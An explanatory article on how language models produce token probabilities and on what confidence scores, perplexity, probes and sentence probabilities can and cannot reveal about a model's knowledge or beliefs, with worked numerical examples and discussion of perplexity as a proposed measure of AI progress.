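# What Perplexity, Token Probabilities and Embeddings Reveal About a Language Model's Beliefs

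## How does a language model produce probabilities, and how is confidence scored?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots write by repeating this step, one piece at a time. Researchers with enough access can read the probabilities and the internal vectors (lists of numbers) from which the network computes them. They use both to judge how sure a model is, for instance to flag answers that are likely to be wrong or to decide when a system should look a fact up instead of answering from memory. Many go further and treat the numbers as the model's confidence. Keeling and Street (2024) observe in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who evaluate language models commonly credit them with *credences*, which are degrees of belief in propositions.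 But a next-token probability appears to be a forecast about text. Treating it as a belief about the world requires an argument, which has to start with how the network computes the probability.

### From a text to a probability

Keeling and Street use the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. A program first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Every token in the model's vocabulary has an ID number. The first part of the network, the embedding layer, replaces each ID with a vector called the token's input *embedding*, which is often several thousand numbers long. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have embeddings that are close together.

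The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines the vector with information from the vectors at earlier positions and outputs a new vector, called a *hidden state*. A six-token prompt in a sixty-layer model therefore produces 360 hidden states. The model computes its prediction from the final layer's hidden state at the last token, the question mark.

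Getting from that hidden state to a prediction takes one matrix multiplication. The *unembedding matrix* has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The network multiplies each row with the final hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives that token's *logit*: a raw score that can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

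$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia", with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With 5 added, the logits become 7.0, 6.0 and 5.1. Each exponential is multiplied by $e^5$ (about 148), and so is their total, so the factor cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between logits, and a logit of 2.0 means nothing on its own. A network that scored all three names very low would give them the same probabilities as one that scored them all very high, provided the gaps were the same. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the available tokens, and they show only how those tokens compare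 with one another.

In practice software works with *log-probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, through a function called *log-softmax*:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second term is 2.42 in the example, which makes the three log-probabilities −0.42, −1.42 and −2.32. A log-probability is never above zero, and zero means certainty. Logarithms are useful because the probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below 1, and computers round very small products down to zero. Adding logarithms avoids this.

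Whoever runs the model can set the *temperature*, a number the software divides every logit by before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the distribution, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

| | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
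| Quentin | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Sofia | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.03 |

The hidden states and logits for this prediction are identical in all three columns, but the probability of "David" ranges from 0.50 to 0.86. Anyone who reports a token probability as a measure of confidence should therefore also report the temperature. It is usually 1, but researchers sometimes fit another value to make the probabilities more accurate, which is called temperature scaling.

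To generate text, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If it picks "David", the next distribution is conditional on "David", and "Fincher" is likely to get most of the probability.

### Where the numbers come from

The values in all these matrices come from training. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Its developers run it over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, usually the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "David" follows a certain passage eight times in ten, the best probability to give it is 0.8. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoner that writes out its working before it answers.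 Developers do this by training it on sample dialogues, or by using rewards, where the algorithm makes outputs more probable if people or automatic checkers scored them well. These rewards need not depend on whether the probabilities match any frequency, so a post-trained model's 0.8 still comes out of a softmax but may no longer be a forecast about text.

### Turning probabilities into a score

*Token confidence* is a general name for scores of how sure a model is, computed from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The simplest score is the probability of the chosen token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a Google guide for developers, gives the example of a model that labels a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. The review reads "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.98,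 while "Positive" and "Negative" are both under 0.01. Dong suggests accepting a label only if its probability is above some threshold, such as 90%.

Another score is the *margin*, the gap between the probabilities of the top two candidates. In the three-name example, it is 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42. Dong instead uses the gap between their log-probabilities, which equals the gap between their logits (exactly 1.0 in this example), and suggests sending a case to a human reviewer when the gap is small.

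*Entropy* takes in the whole distribution. It is the average of the negative log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when every token has the same probability. For three tokens the maximum is $\log 3$, about 1.10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the example has an entropy of 0.85 nats.

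These scores can disagree about which of two predictions is more confident. Suppose the top token has probability 0.66 in both. In the first prediction, one other token has the remaining 0.34, so the margin is 0.32 and the entropy is 0.64. In the second, two other tokens have 0.17 each, so the margin is 0.49 and the entropy is 0.88. The second prediction is more confident by margin but less confident by entropy.

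Scoring confidence involves further choices when several tokens mean the same thing. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) have a model judge whether a claim is true. They add up the probabilities of all tokens that express "true", do the same for "false", and take the absolute difference. But if the top two tokens fall on the same side, they set the score to 1, the maximum. Suppose "True" has 0.30 and "true" has 0.25, while three spellings of "false" have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The totals are 0.55 and 0.45, a difference of only 0.10, but the score is 1 because the top two tokens both mean "true". Such cases may be rare, but a confidence score taken from token probabilities always depends partly on how its designers chose to calculate it.

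Most answers contain many tokens, so scoring a whole answer means combining their probabilities. Adding the tokens' log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer, but it also penalises length, because each further token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than 1. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty words at a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014, whose logarithm is −11.16. A five-word answer with only 0.6 per word has a log-probability of −2.55. The short answer therefore scores far higher, although the model gave every word of the long one a greater probability.

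The standard remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the sum by the number of tokens. The long answer then scores higher, with a mean of −0.22 against −0.51 for the short one. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this mean. Dong uses the mean to check whether the documents a search system fetched for a model support its answers. In a demonstration with an invented knowledge base, the mean was closest to zero when the search had found the right passage.

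Averaging token log-probabilities dilutes the few tokens that matter. In a twenty-token sentence, for example, nineteen tokens might be nearly certain, with a probability of 0.99 each, while the twentieth is a year with a probability of 0.10. The mean log-probability is −0.12, which corresponds to 0.88 per token. This score is high even though the only informative token had a low probability. Some researchers use the lowest token probability instead, or score only the tokens that carry the answer.

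### Judging the score

Dong calls log-probabilities "a direct measure of the model's confidence". A score of 0.98 can be read as a 98% chance of being right only if about 98% of answers with that score are right. Researchers check this in two ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probability and the frequency. In Keeling and Street's wording, a model's estimates are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the propositions to which it assigns 80% are true. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, say from 0.9 to 1.0, from 0.8 to 0.9 and so on down. In each bin $b$ they take the gap between the share of right answers and the average score, and they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$ out of $N$:

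$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A perfect ECE is zero. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to state in words how confident it was about a set of scientific claims, they found an ECE of 23.5 points out of 100. Their own score, which combines the margin with a test of whether the model's explanations are coherent, reduced the ECE to 12.9.

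*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

A confidence score can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. This invented table shows two confidence scores for each of six answers.

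| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Score A puts every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its average is 0.955 and only half the answers are right, so with bins a tenth wide its ECE is 0.455. Score B rates every answer at 0.50, and half of them are right, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Score A is much more useful. Anyone who noticed the pattern could set a threshold at 0.95 and catch every error, whereas no relabelling of Score B would separate right answers from wrong ones.

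AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for quantities that aren't probabilities, such as a mean log-probability or a negative entropy. ECE requires numbers between 0 and 1, and it also depends on the bins. Halving their width raises Score A's error to 0.475. Both measures also depend on the questions, so a score that is calibrated on trivia may be far off on medical questions.

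### Reading the hidden states

All the scores so far are computed from the model's output. Researchers can also use the hidden states directly by training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from those vectors. To build one for correctness, they ask a model a few thousand questions, save the hidden state at the last token of each answer from a chosen layer, and mark each answer right or wrong. Then they fit the probe, often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. They test the probe on questions that weren't used to fit it, and score it with ECE and AUROC as before.

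A probe is similar in form to a row of the unembedding matrix, since both are sets of weights on a hidden state. The unembedding weights come from the model's own training, while the probe's weights come from training on labels that the researchers supplied. A successful probe therefore shows that the hidden state contains information from which a simple formula can recover the labels. The network may not use that information, and the probe may also detect something that only correlates with correctness in the test set, such as the topic of the question.

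### Who can read these numbers

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and record every quantity described above, including hidden states. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has open weights, and NVIDIA (2026) lists a version that has been available to download from Hugging Face since August 2026. People who use a model through its provider's interface see only what the provider returns, and in late 2026 the big American companies return very little.

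OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so log-probabilities aren't available for those two. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but requests for several alternatives at each position often ended in a server error.

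Anthropic and xAI accept requests for log-probabilities but ignore them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calls to Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field in the response as always empty. xAI's *Chat Completions* reference lists log-probabilities as unsupported from Grok 4.20 onwards. Dong's guide announced the feature for Google's Gemini models in July 2025, with up to twenty alternatives per token. Later, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had returned log-probabilities, then suddenly began rejecting requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply said that it was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models".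 If so, outsiders can't repeat Wang and colleagues' Gemini 2.5 margin test on those models.

Without access to log-probabilities, outsiders can ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street describe the second method with their film example, in which 95 answers of "David Fincher" out of 100 give an estimate of 95%. For a reasoning model, counting has an advantage over log-probabilities. Once the written reasoning has ended in "so it was Fincher", the name will have a probability near 1 in the answer, however uncertain the model was when it began. Repeated runs produce different reasoning, and the count averages over them. But counting is imprecise. With 100 runs, an estimate of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and an answer with a true probability of one in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never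 appearing.

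## What does perplexity measure?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a particular text. To compute it, a researcher runs the model over the text and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives "I really like", and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The model doesn't write any of the text, so even if it gave "chocolate" almost no chance, it still gets that word as context for the next prediction.

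The perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given all the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability (nats) | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
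| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 3.32 |
| Mean | | 1.151 | 1.66 |

The perplexity is $e^{1.151}$, or about 3.16. The score is the same as if the model had chosen evenly among 3.16 options at every step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which requires giving every correct token a probability of 1. The fourth token contributes half of the total in the example. If the model had given that token 0.9 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be 1.83.

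Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the actual text, whereas the entropy of a single prediction measures how spread out the model's distribution is, regardless of what comes next. In the earlier example with three directors' names, the entropy is 0.85 nats whichever name follows, but the negative log-probability is 0.42 if the text continues with "David" and 2.32 if it continues with "Sofia".

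### Loss and compression

The mean in the third column, 1.151, is also called the *cross-entropy loss* or *log-perplexity*. Training a base model means lowering this mean over the training text. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the two contain the same information, and researchers often report whichever is more convenient.

Over a large amount of text, the loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy of the text} + \text{cost of the model's errors}$$

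In the earlier example, "David" follows the passage eight times in ten. If "Quentin" follows it the other two times, even the best forecast, 0.8 and 0.2, has an average loss of 0.50 nats, because either name can come next. A model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.59 nats, and the extra 0.09 comes from its inaccurate probabilities. On real text, nobody knows the loss of the best possible forecast, so a high perplexity may mean that the model is poor or that the text is hard to predict.

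The loss also measures compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent, a result that goes back to Claude Shannon's work on coding. A code can store a token of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so likelier tokens get shorter codes. If the sender and the receiver run the same model, the receiver can compute the same probabilities and decode the message. The four tokens above need about 6.64 bits in total, or 1.66 per token, and $2^{1.66}$ is again 3.16.

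A compressor saves bits by predicting what the writer will put next, whether or not it is true. If the writer repeats a myth, the compressor that assigns the highest probability to the myth saves the most bits. Knowledge of the world lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps predict what people write. It often does help. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can better predict the end of a worked calculation.

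### Tokenizers and test texts

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits the text into tokens. The four-token text has a total probability of 0.01. If another model gives the same text the same total probability but splits it into eight tokens, that model's perplexity is only 1.78, although it predicted the text no better.

This matters when people compare different companies' models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. It can also matter for models from the same company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that the company's published figures may not correct for the change.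 The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer tokens for the same text and more bits in each, so uncorrected figures would understate the progress between those two models. The choice between tokens and words can also cause mistakes. According to *Measuring a Language Model* (skeptric), the documentation of the software company Hugging Face gives a wrong score for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a standard test set, because it averages over tokens instead of words.

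The usual remedy is to divide by something that the tokenizer can't change. *Bits per byte* is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

If the example text is sixteen bytes long, both models score 6.64 / 16, or 0.415 bits per byte, even though their perplexities are 3.16 and 1.78.

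Perplexity also depends on the test text, and bits per byte doesn't correct for this. Code is more repetitive than poetry, and a model that saw a lot of code in training will do better on code. Models also generally get a lower perplexity when they can use a longer context, as the tutorial site Brain Drip notes. If the test text was in the training data, the model may have memorised it, so researchers use *held-out* text that they kept out of training. A perplexity of 8 means little without the name of the test text, the tokenizer and the context length.

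### Perplexity as a score for a whole model

Perplexity on a fixed held-out text gives a single score for a whole model. In a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which companies rarely disclose. In a passage Davidmanheim quotes, he proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, or one bit per token.

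The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. The lines show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three years and a bit up to February, and then by the same amount again in five or six months.

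The change may not be as sharp as it looks. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The training mix could also explain part of the drop. Developers adjust the share of code in the training data, for example, to improve pretraining, according to Raschka, and a model trained on more code should do better on a test made of code even if it improved at nothing else. Still, Raschka finds it fascinating how well the measure matches people's impressions of the models' performance.

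The early part of the curve is in some ways more informative. thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. Those gains came almost entirely from post-training.

This was the main theme of Anthropic's reply in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so it doesn't measure what that stage adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026)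 reports the numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 probably started from much the same base model as GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss as one another, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the minimum it will be able to do, but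 not the maximum.

Kaplan also has two objections specific to using loss as a limit. One is that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. The other, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, is that developers could shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. Zach Stein-Perlman similarly commented to Davidmanheim that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

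An average over a large text also reveals almost nothing about particular pieces of knowledge, so two models can have the same perplexity and disagree about many facts. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on a certain set of facts, and learning them raises a model's probability for each such token from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. That is less than a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 in the table, which itself looks negligible.

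### Why a falsehood can have the lower perplexity

Researchers can also compute the perplexity of a single sentence, but a low value does not show that the model accepts what the sentence says. The familiar myth "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" probably has a lower perplexity than the less familiar truth "Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau". Few words other than "brains" fit after "Humans use only ten percent of their", while the second sentence opens with a rare name that the tokenizer has to split into several unlikely pieces.

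Suppose each sentence has five tokens. The model gives the tokens in the myth probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the tokens in the true sentence 0.01, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.05. The perplexity is 1.7 for the myth and 6.7 for the true sentence. These probabilities measure how predictable the words are, not how likely it is that humans use only a tenth of their brains. The myth's words are predictable because people have repeated them for decades.

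Articles that debunk the myth also make it more predictable, because they usually quote it, for example in "It is a myth that humans use only ten percent of their brains". That sentence is true, but it contains the false one verbatim, so training on it teaches the model the same sequence of words. A model could therefore call the claim a myth whenever asked and still give the false sentence on its own a low perplexity. Conversely, a typing error raises the perplexity of a true sentence without making it less true.

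### Recognising training data

If perplexity partly reflects familiarity, it might reveal whether a text was in the training data. Copyright holders would like to know this, and so would researchers who worry that a model has already seen the questions on a test. The simplest method is to guess that any text with a perplexity below some threshold was in the data. But formulaic text has a low perplexity even if the model has never seen it.

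In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed a refinement called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. They reasoned that an unseen text probably contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer. With K at 25, the four-token example keeps only the token with probability 0.1 and scores −2.30, whereas the mean over all four tokens is −1.15. The researchers used 20% on real texts, which are much longer.

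"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" tested Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia pages. It treated older pages as seen by the models and pages about events after the end of the training data as unseen. Min-K% Prob reached an average AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for plain perplexity. That is better than chance, but far too low to prove whether a model has seen a particular text.

Later work suggests that even this result was too favourable. The seen and unseen pages differed in date, and therefore in subject and vocabulary. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers that used only the texts, without a language model. These classifiers did better than the published methods on the same Wikipedia test and several others like it. A high score on such a test may show only that a method can tell old text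 from new.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and took their unseen texts from a part of the same collection that the developers had set aside. In most of their experiments, Min-K% Prob, perplexity and the other methods barely beat chance. The researchers suggest this is because the models trained on an enormous collection only about once, so each document had little effect on them, and because unseen documents share many phrases with the training data, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The methods worked better on models that had trained on the same data more times.

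Perplexity can identify text that appeared in the training data often enough for the model to memorise it, but it is nearly useless for identifying a document that appeared only once. The familiarity it reflects is mostly with a text's phrases, subject and style, which thousands of other texts can share.

### Minimal pairs

Since so many things affect the probability of a sentence, researchers often compare two sentences that differ in only one respect. Linguists call these *minimal pairs*. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" differ only in the verb, so if a model gives the first a higher probability, the likely reason is grammar.

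Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) worked out when this inference is sound in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They assume that a writer starts with a message and then puts it into words, usually grammatically but sometimes with a mistake. In simplified form, the log-probability of a sentence $s$ that expresses a message $m$ is

$$\log P(s) = \log P(m) + \log P(s \mid m)$$

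A sentence's log-probability combines how likely anyone is to express its message with how likely they are to word it that way. Both sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the message's likelihood and leaves only the difference in how likely the two wordings are.

Without the pairing, differences in how probable the messages are can outweigh differences in how probable the wordings are. Suppose a common message has a probability of one in a million, a strange one has a probability of one in a trillion, and for each message writers choose a given grammatical wording half the time and a given ungrammatical one 0.5% of the time. Within each pair, the grammatical sentence is 100 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical version of the common message is 10,000 times as probable as the grammatical version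 of the strange one, so no probability threshold could separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

The researchers tested three predictions of this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and all three held. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on a shared message. The difference in probability within a pair correlated with the difference in people's judgements of the two sentences. When the researchers ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Probability can therefore be good evidence of what a model has learned about grammar, if the sentences being compared share a message.

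Truth is harder to isolate this way. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by only one word, but that word changes the message. The probability of the message cancels out when comparing grammar, but here it remains, and it includes everything that makes one city more likely to be mentioned than the other. Sydney is larger and more famous, and many people wrongly think it is the capital.

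A researcher can remove part of this by testing both cities in a second sentence about another place. Sydney is the capital of the state of New South Wales, so each city makes one sentence true and the other false. The probabilities here are invented.

| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The capital of New South Wales is | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the model gives the false answer, "Sydney", a higher probability than "Canberra". But the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are 0.8 in that row and only 0.056 in the second, about 14 times lower. A general bias toward the more common word would affect both rows equally, so it can't explain the difference.

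So the model does connect Canberra with Australia's capital, but this may only be an association between words that often appear together. To rule that out, the test needs pairs in which the false sentence has the stronger association. It also needs changes of wording, such as negation, that alter the truth but not the associations. After "The capital of Australia is not", a model that tracked truth should favour "Sydney" over "Canberra". Even that result would be ambiguous, because people mostly deny things that others might believe, which makes "not Sydney" a likely phrase whether or not the model tracks truth.

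The method also relies on an assumption about what people write. Hu and colleagues could assume that people mostly write grammatically. Using sentence probabilities to infer truth in the same way requires assuming that people write the true sentence in a pair more often than the false one. That assumption fails for popular misconceptions, where knowing what the model takes to be true would be most useful.

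## Is the probability of a sentence the probability that it is true?

After the words "I tossed the coin and it landed on", a model might give "heads" a probability of 0.75 as the next word. This equals the chance that the coin landed heads only if writers report heads exactly as often as it happens. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that language model researchers often make this assumption, or a similar one, without noticing.

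### Three tasks for one coin

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks a model's probabilities might be used for. *Distribution estimation* means matching how often each string occurs in a body of text. *Response prediction* means giving the single best answer to a question. *Target distribution estimation* means estimating the probabilities of something other than the text, such as events in the world.

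They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about it mention heads in 75% of their reports. A model that did its task perfectly would then give "heads" these probabilities:

| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about the toss | 0.75 |
| Guess the result of a toss nobody has seen | 1.00 |
| Estimate the chance of heads | 0.60 |

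A model trained to guess well should put a probability of 1.00 on "heads", even though the coin still lands heads only 60% of the time. Someone who always says "heads" is right 60% of the time, while someone who says "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

Training a base model is distribution estimation, and post-training moves the model towards response prediction. Because rewards go to individual answers, the average reward is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring answer. But developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which keeps some probability on other answers.

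The ideal probability of a word also depends on the prompt. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model's probability for "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the right answer is "are", and its ideal probability is close to 1.

Wagner and Abend use this to reinterpret the common finding that post-trained models are overconfident because the probabilities of their answers exceed the share that are right. They call this interpretation a "category error", since the two numbers aren't supposed to match. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 30% chance of being right, and every other date has less than 1%. The model should still give its best guess every time.

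This explains why a gap is unsurprising, but token probabilities can still carry information about correctness. Some text, such as the answer key to an exam, reports the truth quite faithfully. If the key lists "B" for seven in ten questions of a certain sort, and a base model can't tell those questions apart, its best forecast is a 0.7 probability that the key lists "B". If the key is reliable, that is also the chance that B is correct. Wagner and Abend accept that the two probabilities coincide when writers know the outcome and always report it, but they doubt that much real text is like this.

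### What people leave unsaid

*Reporting bias* is people's tendency not to state the obvious. Wagner and Abend give the example of bananas, which are mostly yellow, though writers rarely mention it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) counted phrases in Google's collection of digitised books and found "green banana" about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". A model that matched those counts would choose "green" over "yellow" 81% of the time.

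To test whether models pick up this bias, Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 familiar objects appears in each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with the predictions of three families of small language models. The predictions were closer to the text than to people's judgements. For objects with one typical colour, the best model named that colour 43% of the time, no better than counting phrases in the books (44%).

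Larger models do much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with five solved examples in the prompt. Both named the right colour for over 80% of the single-colour objects. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

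The prompt's opening, "It is known that most bananas have the color", may have helped, because people who write "most" are usually stating a general fact. In a story, after "She picked up a", a perfect forecaster of text should still favour the colours that writers actually mention. A model could therefore complete the general statement correctly and still give "green banana" a higher probability than "yellow banana" elsewhere.

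Writers can also be wrong. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80% thought the Earth was round, 10% thought it was flat and 10% weren't sure. A model that answered in those proportions would give one user in ten the answer that the Earth is flat. The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the probability that the answer is right. If 101 judges decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of them will give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

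### Several wordings for one answer

Even if writers were perfectly informed and reported everything, an answer's probability would depend on how many ways there are to put it. Suppose someone asks a model how the coin landed, and it gives these strings the following probabilities:

| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.35 |
| "heads" | 0.30 |
| "Heads" | 0.20 |
| "it landed heads" | 0.10 |
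| anything else | 0.05 |

The most likely string is "tails", but three of the strings mean heads, and their probabilities add up to 0.60. Heads is therefore the most likely meaning, although a program that compared only the strings "heads" and "tails" would report tails.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and found it in real models. The paper describes asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. With "USA" and "Canada" as the options, "USA" gets the higher probability, but "Canada" does when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA". Small changes of detail also affect the probability. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The (3:30AM) string is therefore about 55 times less likely, although it is almost as plausible a reason for the bar to close.

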